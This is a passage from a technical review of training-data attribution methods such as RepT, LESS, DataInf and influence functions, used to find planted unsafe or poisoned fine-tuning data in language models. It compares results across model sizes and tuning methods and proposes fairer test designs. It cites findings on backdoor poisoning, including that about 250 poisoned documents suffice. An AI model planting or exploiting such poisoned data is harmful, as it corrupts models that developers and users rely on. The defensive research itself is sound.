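| TracIn (LN) | 0.683 | 0.283 |
| Influence functions | 0.108 | out of memory |
| DataInf | 0.035 | out of memory |
| RapidIn | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The second comes from DATE-LM, where Jiao and colleagues report a mean AUPRC over three sets of planted unsafe data. These are the scores without distractors.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
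|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.989 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.627 |
| Grad Sim | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 |
| Grad Dot | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.371 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.609 | no result |
| DataInf | 0.563 | 0.552 | no result |

The tables compare models that differ in more than size. In them, gradient-based methods seem to get worse as models grow, while methods that use activations hold up or improve. LESS loses more than half its precision between 7B and 70B in the first table, but that drop depends on a 7B score that conflicts with another in the same paper. In DATE-LM, LESS beats Rep-Sim on Pythia-1B and falls far behind it on Llama-3.1-8B.

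### Two scores for the same 7B model

If we use the lower 7B scores from the main RepT results, LESS falls only from 0.425 at 7B to 0.380 at 70B, and TracIn (LN) rises from 0.281 to 0.283. Almost all of the apparent effect of size therefore depends on which 7B scores are right.

A mislabelled cutoff does not explain the conflict, because no single list length fits both methods' scores. Precision in the main results falls as the list gets longer. LESS has a P@10 of 0.904, so its 0.851 would fit a list of slightly more than ten examples, but TracIn (LN) has a P@10 of only about 0.64, so its 0.683 would fit a list of fewer than ten. The cause could be different test prompts, a different training run or a different planted set. The released code should show whether the two tables share a configuration, and running both sizes from one script would settle the matter.

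Numerical precision may also differ between the two sizes. Li and colleagues ran every experiment on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. The weights of a 70B model take about 140 GB at 16 bits each, so the team must have stored them at lower precision or kept some of them outside the GPU. The 7B model needs only about 14 GB and would fit easily. Rounding the weights adds errors to the gradients, so if the team rounded only the larger model's weights, those errors could explain part of any drop in its score.

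### What near-perfect scores can hide

RepT's P@100 falls by only 0.014 between 7B and 70B, which looks like near-immunity to size. However, a method close to the ceiling can lose a lot of its signal before its precision changes much. Suppose that the scores of planted and clean examples follow bell curves of equal width, with means $\delta$ standard deviations apart. If the size test used the same mixture as the main one, with 250 planted and 4,750 clean examples, then

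$$250\,\Phi(\delta - t) + 4{,}750\,\Phi(-t) = 100, \qquad \mathrm{P@100} = 2.5\,\Phi(\delta - t)$$

where $t$ is the score of the 100th example, measured from the mean of the clean ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each P@100 then corresponds to one value of $\delta$.

| Method | $\delta$ at 7B | $\delta$ at 70B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| LESS | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
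| TracIn (LN) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

On this reading, RepT lost almost as much separation as TracIn (LN), but it started with far more. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and RepT could also have produced the same averages by failing completely on a few queries. Still, a fall of 0.014 near the ceiling is not directly comparable to a fall of 0.4 in the middle of the range. A harder test set, on which no method scores close to 1, would show more clearly which method worsens most as models get larger.

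### The order changes between two models of the same size

In DATE-LM, the order of LESS and Rep-Sim reverses between Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models have about a billion parameters, so size can't explain the reversal. They belong to different families, with different pre-training data and architectures. The wider gap at 8B may still be related to size.

The comparison within the Llama family is better, but its averages conceal opposite trends.

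| Method and planted set | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, ToxicChat | 0.294 | 0.499 |
| LESS, XSTest-Response | 0.792 | 0.615 |
| LESS, JailbreakBench | 1.000 | 0.767 |
| Rep-Sim, ToxicChat | 0.632 | 0.989 |
| Rep-Sim, XSTest-Response | 0.792 | 0.999 |
| Rep-Sim, JailbreakBench | 0.854 | 0.980 |

As model size increased, LESS improved by 0.205 on ToxicChat and got worse on the other two datasets. A benchmark with more data like ToxicChat would have shown LESS improving with size.

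Rep-Sim's scores were higher on the 8B model than on the 1B model for all three sets, but this gain disappears when the data contains distractors. Its average is then 0.597 on the 1B model and 0.585 on the 8B model. On ToxicChat with distractors, it scores 0.602 on the 8B model, close to the 0.61 expected from a method that finds every harmful request and ignores the answer. The larger model's activations seem to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones much better, but they don't seem to separate harmful answers from refusals any better.

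### Training settings

Jiao and colleagues trained the 1B models with a batch size of 4 and the 8B model with a batch size of 1, because of limited memory. They used the same number of epochs (5), learning rate (0.00001) and LoRA rank (8) for both sizes. On the ToxicChat set without distractors, which has 10,097 examples, a 1B model therefore gets about 12,600 updates and the 8B model about 50,500. Adam's step size depends mainly on the learning rate and only weakly on the size of the gradient, so four times as many updates could move the weights considerably further, depending on how often successive updates cancel out.

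More training can make a gradient method less accurate because an example that the model already fits produces a small gradient. The gradient at each word of a planted answer is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that word, so raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the gradient ten times smaller. Grad Dot depends on gradient length, so it will then rank the example lower even though the model learned it well.

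Grad Dot did worse on the larger model, while Grad Sim, which ignores gradient length, held up better. On JailbreakBench, Grad Dot's score fell from 1.000 on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.274 on Llama-3.1-8B, while Grad Sim's fell only to 0.820. On the false-fact task, Grad Dot's recall at 50 fell from 0.465 to 0.226, and Grad Sim's rose from 0.584 to 0.626. The difference in batch size could explain this pattern, but larger models also often fit their training data faster, which could produce the same pattern with equal batch sizes. Retraining the 1B model with a batch size of 1 would separate the effect of batch size from that of model size.

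Batch size affects LESS in a second way, because LESS uses Adam's running averages, which are noisier when each update comes from a single example.

Scores can also change a lot after a small change to the training data. On Pythia-1B with ToxicChat, Grad Sim's AUPRC rose from 0.106 to 0.362 when Jiao and colleagues added 66 distractors. Adding clean examples to a fixed ranking cannot raise AUPRC, so the ranking of the other examples must have changed, presumably because the model had trained on the distractors too. This increase, whether caused by the distractors or by random variation between training runs, is much larger than the 0.068 drop in LESS's average between the two Llama models.

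### Prior knowledge and the strength of the planted data

A larger model may already be able to give the planted answers before it is trained on them. After fine-tuning on clean data alone, Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 11.3% of the ToxicChat test prompts and Llama-3.1-8B to 32.0%. Training on the planted examples would then change the larger model less, so their gradients may be smaller, and a method that accurately measures their effect should give them lower scores. Rep-Sim does not measure that effect, so its scores are not lowered in this way.

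Prior knowledge can have the opposite effect when the planted facts are false. If a model already predicts the correct origin of a cheese, a planted example that gives a false origin starts with a large gradient, because training has to overturn that prediction. The same increase in size could therefore raise a gradient method's score on one kind of fault and lower it on another.

Planted data also changed the models' behaviour by different amounts, which should affect any method that tracks causes. But the published scores do not consistently rise with the size of that change. On XSTest-Response, the estimated share of unsafe answers due to planting was 24% for Llama-3.2-1B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, yet LESS scored lower on the 8B model. On JailbreakBench, the shares were 10% and 7%, and LESS fell from a perfect score on the 1B model to 0.767 on the 8B model. These shares come from 10 or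 30 prompts, so they are too uncertain to rule out a relationship. For RepT, the published attack success rates cover Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not Llama-2-70B. If the 70B model learned the harmful behaviour less thoroughly, its lower precision would be partly due to its training.

### Does compression explain the drop?

LESS compresses every gradient to 8,192 numbers, whatever the size of the model. With the LoRA settings in the RepT paper, an uncompressed gradient has about 2.1 million numbers for Llama-2-7B and 8.2 million for Llama-2-70B. LESS therefore shrinks each gradient by a factor of 256 for the 7B model and 1,000 for the 70B model.

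This sounds like a serious handicap for the larger model, but the error of a random projection depends mainly on how many numbers remain. For two vectors with a cosine near zero, the typical error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8{,}192}} \approx 0.011$$

at either size. Compression would hurt the 70B model more only if its planted and clean examples had cosines that were closer together, so that an error of 0.011 changed their order more often.

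Unlike LESS, TracIn (LN) and Grad Sim do not compress their gradients, but their scores fell too. TracIn (LN) lost 59% of its precision between 7B and 70B, slightly more than the 55% that LESS lost. In DATE-LM, Grad Sim's score fell by 0.119 between the two Llama models, and LESS's fell by 0.068. Compression is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of either drop.

### The queries change too

DATE-LM's false-fact task uses a separate set of queries for each model, made up of only the questions that the model consistently answers with the planted falsehood. One model's set may be easier than another's.

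BM25 never uses the model, so the differences between its scores for the three models show how much the different queries matter.

| Method | Pythia-1B, recall at 50 | Llama-3.2-1B, recall at 50 | Llama-3.1-8B, recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Grad Sim | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

BM25's recall rose by 0.077 between the two Llama models, although the method itself did not change. The queries alone could therefore explain the smaller gains for Grad Sim (0.042) and Rep-Sim (0.073). LESS fell by 0.082 even though the queries apparently became easier, which makes its drop more convincing. BM25 is only a rough measure of query difficulty, because a query that is easy for word matching may not be easy for a gradient method.

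### Methods that did not run on the larger model

Both tables have gaps at the larger size. Influence functions and DataInf ran out of memory on Llama-2-70B. Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC and DataInf out at 8B because neither method scaled to that size in their set-up. These gaps reflect the hardware and the implementation, and are not evidence about how accurate the methods would be. With a different set-up, Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for a model with 52 billion parameters.

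Missing scores can distort comparisons of both ranks and averages. Grad Dot ranks last of six methods on Llama-3.2-1B and last of four on Llama-3.1-8B, so its rank rises from sixth to fourth even though its AUPRC falls from 0.550 to 0.371. Averages are distorted in the same way when the missing methods are weak ones. The five methods that Li and colleagues compared with RepT had a mean P@100 of 0.342 at 7B, and the three that still ran at 70B had a mean of 0.229 there. Those same three had a mean of 0.523 at 7B, so their mean fell by 0.294, more than twice the 0.113 difference between the two overall averages.

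Missing scores also make it easy to overstate the best method's lead. RepT scored highest of the four methods that produced a score at 70B, but this does not show that it would beat an influence function that had enough memory to run. The influence function's score at 7B is only a weak guide, because the order of methods can change between models. Tables should compare sizes only for methods that ran at both, and mark the other scores as missing. Giving a failed run a score of zero would treat a memory limit as a ranking error.

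DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* have a related problem, because each leaderboard ranks every combination of method and model in a single list. On toxicity without distractors, Rep-Sim ranks first with Llama-3.1-8B, fourth with Llama-3.2-1B and eighth with Pythia-1B. A new method could therefore gain several places just by using a different model. On false facts, the top three entries all use Llama-3.1-8B. EK-FAC has the highest mean reciprocal rank of any method on Llama-3.2-1B, but it has no 8B entry and its best position is sixth. Filtering the list to one model before comparing methods avoids this problem.

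### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

A developer may care more about whether a small model's ranking of training examples is good enough to use for a large model than about which size gets the best score. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) studied this question, though not with harmful data.

They first trained language models of different sizes on ten training distributions. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods produced the other four. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the distributions that gave a small model a low loss also gave a low loss to a reference model with 760 million parameters. A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, generally matched the reference model closely. A model with 40 million parameters matched it closely on four test sets but less closely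 on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

The small models were informative even on some tasks where their accuracy was no better than guessing. This could be useful for studying harmful behaviour, because planted data could lower a small model's loss on complete unsafe answers even if the model never gives one and its attack success rate stays at zero.

However, swapping Wikipedia for another source changes the whole training set, whereas a search for harmful data concerns a few hundred examples. The results were also less consistent for individual test examples, and attributing one harmful answer depends on agreement at that level. The small and large models agreed on the great majority of examples in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but on fewer in SQuAD.

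Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. They computed scores from networks of different widths with TRAK, a method related to influence functions, and measured each set's linear datamodeling score (LDS) against the largest network. On ImageNet, the largest network's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from smaller networks had an LDS of at least 0.19, even when the network was 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the LDS dropped sharply only when the network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

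This design avoids many of the problems in the RepT and DATE-LM comparisons. It tests how well each set of scores predicts the same large model, so differences in behaviour, prior knowledge and retraining noise affect every set equally. The small drop from 0.21 to 0.19 is therefore quite good evidence that the small networks were adequate substitutes in this test.

But an LDS of 0.21 is low, and Khaddaj and colleagues warn that better attribution methods might depend on size in a different way. Two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth can be almost unrelated to each other, so similar scores do not guarantee that a small model and a large one would flag the same examples. Khaddaj and colleagues show that, for some test images, models of different sizes share some of their most helpful and most harmful training examples, but they do not measure how many.

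A third experiment used small language models to choose pre-training data for the 760M model. The benefit over random data began to shrink once the small model's training compute was lower than the large model's by a factor of about four, compared with 175 in the first experiment. How far a small model can replace a large one therefore depends on the task, and a result for average loss doesn't carry over to attribution.

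MATES, one of the methods that Jiao and colleagues tested for choosing pre-training data, measures the influence of some examples directly by training the large model on each for one step. It then trains a small BERT text model to predict the influence of the rest. After 30,000 steps of pre-training, a Pythia-1B model had an average accuracy of 49.83% with random selection, 50.13% with MATES, and 50.36% with direct measurement. MATES kept a little over half of the gain from direct measurement, though a new training seed can change these averages by up to 0.1 points.

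The equivalent test for harmful data would rank the training set with a 1B model, remove the top-ranked examples, and fine-tune an 8B model on the rest. It would also fine-tune a second 8B model without the examples an 8B model ranks highest, and several more without randomly chosen examples. If the first two models are about equally safe, and both are safer than the models with random deletions, the 1B model's ranking is good enough for cleaning the data, even if its AUPRC is lower than that of the 8B model's ranking.

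### Designing a fair comparison

A better comparison would use one family of models that differ as little as possible apart from size. Pythia is a good candidate because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. The comparison needs at least three sizes to distinguish a trend from the peculiarities of one model. Every model should have the same training examples, batch size and numerical precision. If a large model needs smaller batches, gradient accumulation can keep the effective batch size the same by adding up the gradients of several batches before each update.

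Using the same learning rate for every model size keeps the training recipe constant, but that rate might suit one model better than another. Researchers could instead tune the learning rate for each size. They should also tune the attribution methods' settings, such as the damping in an influence function or the choice of layer for activations. Jiao and colleagues searched for good damping values but give only one for each method, 0.00001 for DataInf and 0.0000001 for EK-FAC. The tuning should use a separate planted set, or the method with the most settings will have an unfair advantage.

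Models of different sizes do not learn a behaviour equally well from the same training, so it may not be possible to match them on both training and behaviour. Researchers can save several checkpoints of each model, score the rankings at each one, and compare sizes first after the same number of updates, then at the points where planting has raised the attack success rate by the same amount, such as 30 percentage points. If LESS gets worse with size in the first comparison but not in the second, the cause is probably how far each model has learned the behaviour. The loss on held-out unsafe answers would be a useful second measure because it can change before the attack success rate does.

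All the models should answer the same queries. If some models never misbehave on a given prompt, evaluators can restrict the comparison to prompts on which every model misbehaves, although this favours easy cases. Using recorded answers removes the need for every model to misbehave, but those answers may share a style with the planted data. Reporting BM25 scores for every set of queries would at least reveal large differences in difficulty.

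The number of training runs depends on the size of the effect. If a method's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two sizes with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about

$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.05 and the 0.068 by which LESS fell between the Llama models, $R$ is about nine. Three runs of each could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.11. To show that size affects one method more than another, researchers should calculate the gap between the two methods within each run and compare those gaps across sizes. This removes any variation that moves both scores together.

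### The same number of planted examples or the same share?

If every model is fine-tuned on the same dataset, the number of planted examples and their share of the data are both constant. If larger models also train on more data, as they usually do in pre-training, evaluators must choose which of the two to hold constant. Khaddaj and colleagues, for instance, increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

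*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep the number of planted examples constant across model sizes. The study pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If this also holds for other kinds of harm, keeping the share constant would give the larger models far more planted data than they need. The examples would then be highly redundant, and a removal test might show no effect even after most of them were deleted.

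Using the same number of planted examples makes scores hard to compare, however, because the base rate falls as the dataset grows. With 250 planted examples, the imaginary detector from the earlier base-rate example would have a precision of about 18% in a dataset of 100,000 and about 1% in one of two million, so it would seem much worse on the larger model.

Researchers can avoid this by training models of both sizes with the same number of planted examples and keeping the planted share of the scored examples constant. After training the larger model on all two million examples, they would rank only the 250 planted ones and a random sample of 99,750 clean ones. Precision and AUPRC would then have the same base rate at both sizes. Researchers should also report precision on the full dataset, which will be lower, because a developer will have to search all two million examples.

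## Does it matter whether the model was tuned with LoRA or in full?

Most of the scores so far come from models tuned with LoRA, because it needs far less memory than updating every weight. Developers who tune in full need to know whether the same attribution methods would still work. Scores for gradient-based methods are the most likely to change, since full fine-tuning alters both what the model learns and which weights the gradient covers.

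### What the gradient covers

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, write the gradient of a full weight matrix $W$ as a sum over tokens:

$$G = \sum_t g_t \, a_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. With LoRA, the layer applies $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a constant. By the chain rule, the gradients of the two trained matrices are

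$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s \, G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s \, B^\top G$$

An adapter gradient is therefore a compressed form of $G$, and $A$ and $B$ determine what the compression keeps.

In the RepT experiments, Li and colleagues attached rank-4 adapters to the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each layer. The adapters have about 2.1 million trainable weights, roughly one for every 3,200 of Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion. The query and value matrices contain only 16% of the model's weights, and the adapter gradient compresses the gradient of those matrices by a factor of 512. The reported sizes of uncompressed gradients, 8.0 MB with LoRA and 25.1 GB with full tuning, match these counts at four bytes per number.

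An adapter gradient also depends on the relative sizes of $A$ and $B$. Standard LoRA starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the gradient of $A$ is zero at first, according to *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026). Later in training, each matrix's gradient still depends on the other's magnitude (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026).

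Rescaling LoRA's two matrices, $A$ and $B$, can change a ranking without changing the model. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves their product $BA$ the same, but multiplies dot products between $B$'s gradients by four and divides those between $A$'s gradients by four. Suppose one training example scores 2 from $B$ and 0 from $A$, while another scores 0 from $B$ and 3 from $A$. The second example ranks higher at first. After the rescaling, the first scores 8 and the second scores 0.75, so the order reverses.

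### The one direct comparison on harmful data

Li and colleagues tested the same attribution methods on Llama-2-7B after both kinds of tuning. The table gives P@100 on harmful answers.

| Method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| LESS | 0.851 | 0.283 |
| TracIn (LN) | 0.683 | out of memory |
| Influence functions | 0.108 | out of memory |
| RapidIn | 0.035 | 0.031 |
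| DataInf | 0.035 | out of memory |

Only the LESS scores suggest that the tuning method matters. RapidIn is no better than chance in either column, and three methods have no score for full fine-tuning. RepT's score hardly changes, as expected of a method that compares activations and their gradients instead of weight gradients. But the planted requests in this set are also easy to recognise by their subject, so RepT might score nearly as well on a model without any fine-tuning. Running RepT on the original Llama-2-7B would show whether either kind of tuning contributes to its score.

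It is unclear how much worse LESS does with full fine-tuning. Its top 100 contained about 85 planted examples with LoRA and 28 with full fine-tuning, a drop of about 57. But the main results in the same paper give LESS a P@100 of 0.425 with LoRA, which would make the drop about 14.

### What else changed between the two runs

The batch size was 8 for LoRA and 2 for full fine-tuning. If both runs lasted three epochs, the LoRA model had 1,875 updates and the fully tuned model had 7,500. Li and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for the fully tuned model, so it may have learned the harmful behaviour better or worse than the LoRA model did.

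To save memory, they also trained the full model in 16-bit precision, which can erase small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged.

Even with identical settings, the two procedures would produce different models. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) compared which words in a prompt most affected the output of models tuned with LoRA, with QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed base model) and in full. The LoRA and QLoRA models' similarity to each other differed significantly from their similarity to the fully tuned model. This suggests that the tuning method affects how a model processes the same text, although the study examined words in the input rather than training examples.

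The fully tuned column in the RepT paper tests a variant of LESS, so the attribution method changed along with the tuning method. Xia and colleagues designed LESS to take gradients through LoRA adapters after a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data. The final model can be tuned with LoRA or in full, although their main experiments used LoRA for both the gradients and the final model. For a fully tuned model, a developer could follow the original design by training a separate LoRA copy to rank the data.

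The extra weights may also make planted examples harder to detect. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a text encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings, leaves out the vocabulary embeddings and the output layer because their gradients are noisy. Suppose the query and value matrices contribute a tenth of each gradient's squared length. Within those matrices, a planted example has a cosine of 0.3 with the query's gradient and a clean one has a cosine of 0.1, while the rest of each example's gradient is unrelated to the query's. The cosines over all weights are then 0.03 and 0.01. The compression in LESS adds a typical error of about 0.011 to each cosine, which is negligible when the gap between the examples is 0.2 but could often reverse their order when the gap is 0.02.

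### Why DataInf suits low-rank tuning

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, recommend their method for LoRA because its approximation should be more accurate when each layer has few trainable weights. Averaging the inverses for individual examples, instead of inverting the average, gives example $k$ the following score for one layer:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(q \cdot g_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(q \cdot g_i)(g_i \cdot g_k)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i \rVert^2}\right)$$

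where $q$ is the query's gradient, $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$ and $\lambda$ is the damping. The first term is Grad Dot. The sum subtracts similarity that the query and the example both share with the rest of the training set.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the error of this approximation is at most proportional to the square of the number of weights in the layer. A full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 512 times as many weights as its rank-4 adapter, so the bound is about 262,000 times larger. They acknowledge that the bound may be pessimistic. In their tests on RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, the correlation between DataInf's scores and exact influence scores generally fell as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 4. On one dataset at rank 1, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for Grad Dot. They tested no fully tuned models, so their case against using DataInf on such models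 rests on the theory.

A simplified case shows how DataInf's approximation can fail even with LoRA. If all the training gradients are at right angles to one another, the exact formula divides $q \cdot g_k$ by $\lVert g_k \rVert^2/N + \lambda$, while DataInf divides it by almost exactly $\lambda$. With 5,000 examples, 32,768 trainable weights in the layer and the damping $\lambda$ that Kwon and colleagues use, $\lVert g_k \rVert^2/N$ is typically about 65 times $\lambda$. DataInf therefore leaves out nearly all of the exact formula's strong correction for gradient length.

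In the earlier example, a short response had a gradient of length 10 and a dot product of 5 with the query, while a harmful response had a gradient of length 2 and a dot product of 1.9. With negligible damping, the exact scores are proportional to 5/100 and 1.9/4, so the harmful response ranks first. DataInf keeps Grad Dot's order, which puts the short response first. This may be why DataInf and Grad Dot had almost the same AUPRC on Llama-3.2-1B in DATE-LM.

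The correction works better when the training gradients share a strong common direction, because every term in the sum then removes part of it. Kwon and colleagues used data of this kind, a set of maths problems written to ten templates. For each test problem, they measured recall, the share of training problems of the same type that an attribution method ranked at the top. On Llama-2-13B-chat, recall was 0.999 for DataInf and 0.258 for Grad Dot.

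### Do influence functions fail on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues, who later developed RepT, reached a much more negative conclusion about influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B, the table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively.

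| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| Grad Dot | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, DataInf did no better than random choice. Rep-Sim was much better at choosing the first example than at finding all the harmful ones. In the same mixture, its top 20 contained 51.3% of the harmful examples for Llama-2-7B but only 16.1% for Mistral-7B. A random list would contain 8%.

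The 2024 paper offers three explanations. One is that the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model has low rank, so damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction has little effect. But low rank alone doesn't make the correction unimportant, because methods such as DataInf build the curvature matrix from the training gradients, and those gradients therefore lie in exactly the directions where the matrix has curvature. In a direction with curvature 1 and damping 0.1, the inverse is about 0.91, whereas the identity approximation gives 10.

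Another explanation is that fine-tuning does not reach a well-defined minimum. The accuracy of the gradient methods varied unpredictably between checkpoints, while Rep-Sim's stayed high. This supports the explanation, but noisy gradients could also produce the same pattern.

The paper's most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful training each moved Llama-2-7B's parameters a distance of 0.13, yet only harmful training made the model unsafe. However, influence functions use the direction of a change as well as its size. The harmless and harmful models were 0.18 apart, which is what two moves of 0.13 at right angles would produce, so their parameters had moved in different directions. A third model, tuned on the mixture, complicates this reading because it behaved like the harmful model but was 0.16 from each of the other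 two.

None of this shows whether LoRA was responsible, because the study included no fully tuned models. Results also vary greatly between studies that both use LoRA. On a dataset of sentence transformations, Grad Dot recovered 98.5% of the matching training examples in the DataInf paper, which tested Llama-2-13B-chat, but 12.6% in the 2024 paper, which tested Llama-2-7B. On maths problems with reasoning steps, it recovered 25.8% in the DataInf paper and 85.1% in the 2024 paper. Model size may explain some of this. The ranking rule may also differ, because the DataInf paper used signed scores, while the 2024 paper treats scores with a large absolute value as influential, whatever their sign.

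Later evidence is more favourable to influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues used Grad Sim, TrackStar and K-FAC on GPT-2-type models and found that the influential examples were relevant on average. Dai and colleagues also found large effects in a controlled removal test on Wikipedia sentences. Both studies concern pre-training, which updates all the weights, so influence functions do not fail on all language models. But the studies tested small models on grammar and factual knowledge, so neither shows that full gradients would find harmful fine-tuning data in a 7B chat model.

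Good detection by Rep-Sim is also not evidence that gradients and activations measure the same thing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven LoRA-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately among methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and depended on the task.

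### Separating the model from the gradient

Researchers could separate the two causes by computing both adapter gradients and full gradients for a LoRA-tuned model and for a fully tuned one. The table gives two invented sets of results for LESS. In one, the entire drop in P@100 comes from the type of gradient, and in the other it comes from how the model was tuned.

| Model tuned with | Gradients of | If the gradient causes the drop | If the model causes the drop |
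|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | adapter | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| LoRA | all weights | 0.283 | 0.851 |
| Full fine-tuning | adapter | 0.851 | 0.283 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The RepT paper reports only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases. Real results could also show an interaction. For example, adapter gradients might work well only on a model that was tuned with an adapter.

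Both mixed combinations are feasible. For a LoRA-tuned model, researchers can add $sBA$ to $W$ and compute the gradient of the merged matrix. For a fully tuned model, they can attach an adapter without changing the model's output. A standard new adapter gives a nonzero gradient only for $B$. PiSSA, one of the variants in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, avoids this by building both adapter matrices from the largest components of $W$. Applying the same decomposition to the change that fine-tuning made to $W$ would probably imitate LoRA more closely, because a LoRA adapter also represents a change to $W$.

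Full gradients can also be compressed enough to store. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) explains that LoGra compresses $a_t$ and $g_t$ separately before combining them, so it never forms the full gradient. Liu and colleagues compress each to 64 numbers in their speed tests, which gives 4,096 numbers per matrix. Llama-2-7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so the compressed gradient has 917,504 numbers, less than half as many as the rank-4 adapter gradient.

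A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning needs the same controls as a comparison of model sizes, including equal numbers of updates and similar attack success rates. Also computing scores from the full gradients of only the query and value matrices would show whether any difference comes from the adapter's low rank or from the layers it leaves out.

Recent studies cover parts of this design, but none of those described here tests all four combinations on the same data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tuned all the weights of Pythia-14M and retrained 100 models on random halves of the data. EK-FAC and Grad Sim predicted the retraining results better than the paper's own method, which had a linear datamodeling score of 0.11. *ZOIF* (2026), which estimates influence without computing gradients directly, tunes all the parameters of Pythia-70M and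 estimates influence over all of them, but uses LoRA for both steps on its larger models. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of the tuning method from the effect of model size. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) examines how redundancy and distractors lower attribution performance, but it fine-tunes with LoRA.

Two other studies that take gradients from a model before fine-tuning have conflicting results. Xia and colleagues used gradients from the original Llama-2-7B to select training data, and the resulting models averaged 46.2% accuracy, barely above the 46.0% for random selection. Gradients taken after a LoRA warm-up raised the average to 49.3%, but the warm-up was not the only difference, because they also had to drop the Adam correction for the original model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, scores from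 the original GPT-2 predicted the behaviour of fine-tuned models slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned GPT-2 did. The best source of gradients may therefore depend on the task and the attribution method.

For a developer who uses full fine-tuning, the most useful missing result is how accurately adapter gradients find planted examples when the model was fully tuned. If they work as well as they do on a LoRA-tuned model, the developer can keep full fine-tuning and use an adapter only to rank the data. Otherwise, good scores on LoRA-tuned models are weak evidence that the method will work on the developer's model.

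## How should memory and running time be reported with accuracy?

A method that ranks training examples well may still be too slow or too large for a developer's hardware. Attribution has four separate costs:

- **Peak GPU memory** is the most memory the GPU needs at any moment. It decides whether a method can run at all.
- **Storage** is the disk space for each training example, plus any matrices that all the examples share.
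- **Preparation** is work that happens once, such as computing a gradient for every training example.
- **Query time** is work that repeats whenever someone investigates another output.

For $N$ training examples and $Q$ queries, storage and time are roughly

$$\text{storage} = S_0 + N s, \qquad \text{time} = T_0 + N t + Q u$$

where $s$ is the stored size of one example, $S_0$ the size of the shared matrices, $T_0$ the fixed set-up time, $t$ the time to process one training example and $u$ the time per query. Someone with a single complaint to investigate mostly pays for $N t$, while a team that audits thousands of outputs cares more about $u$. A paper that gives one figure for time leaves both readers guessing.

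### What "memory" means in the RepT table

Li and colleagues give one memory figure and one time for each method in three settings.

| Method | 7B, LoRA | 70B, LoRA | 7B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | no size, 20.11 h | out of memory | out of memory |
| DataInf | no size, 10.28 h | out of memory | out of memory |
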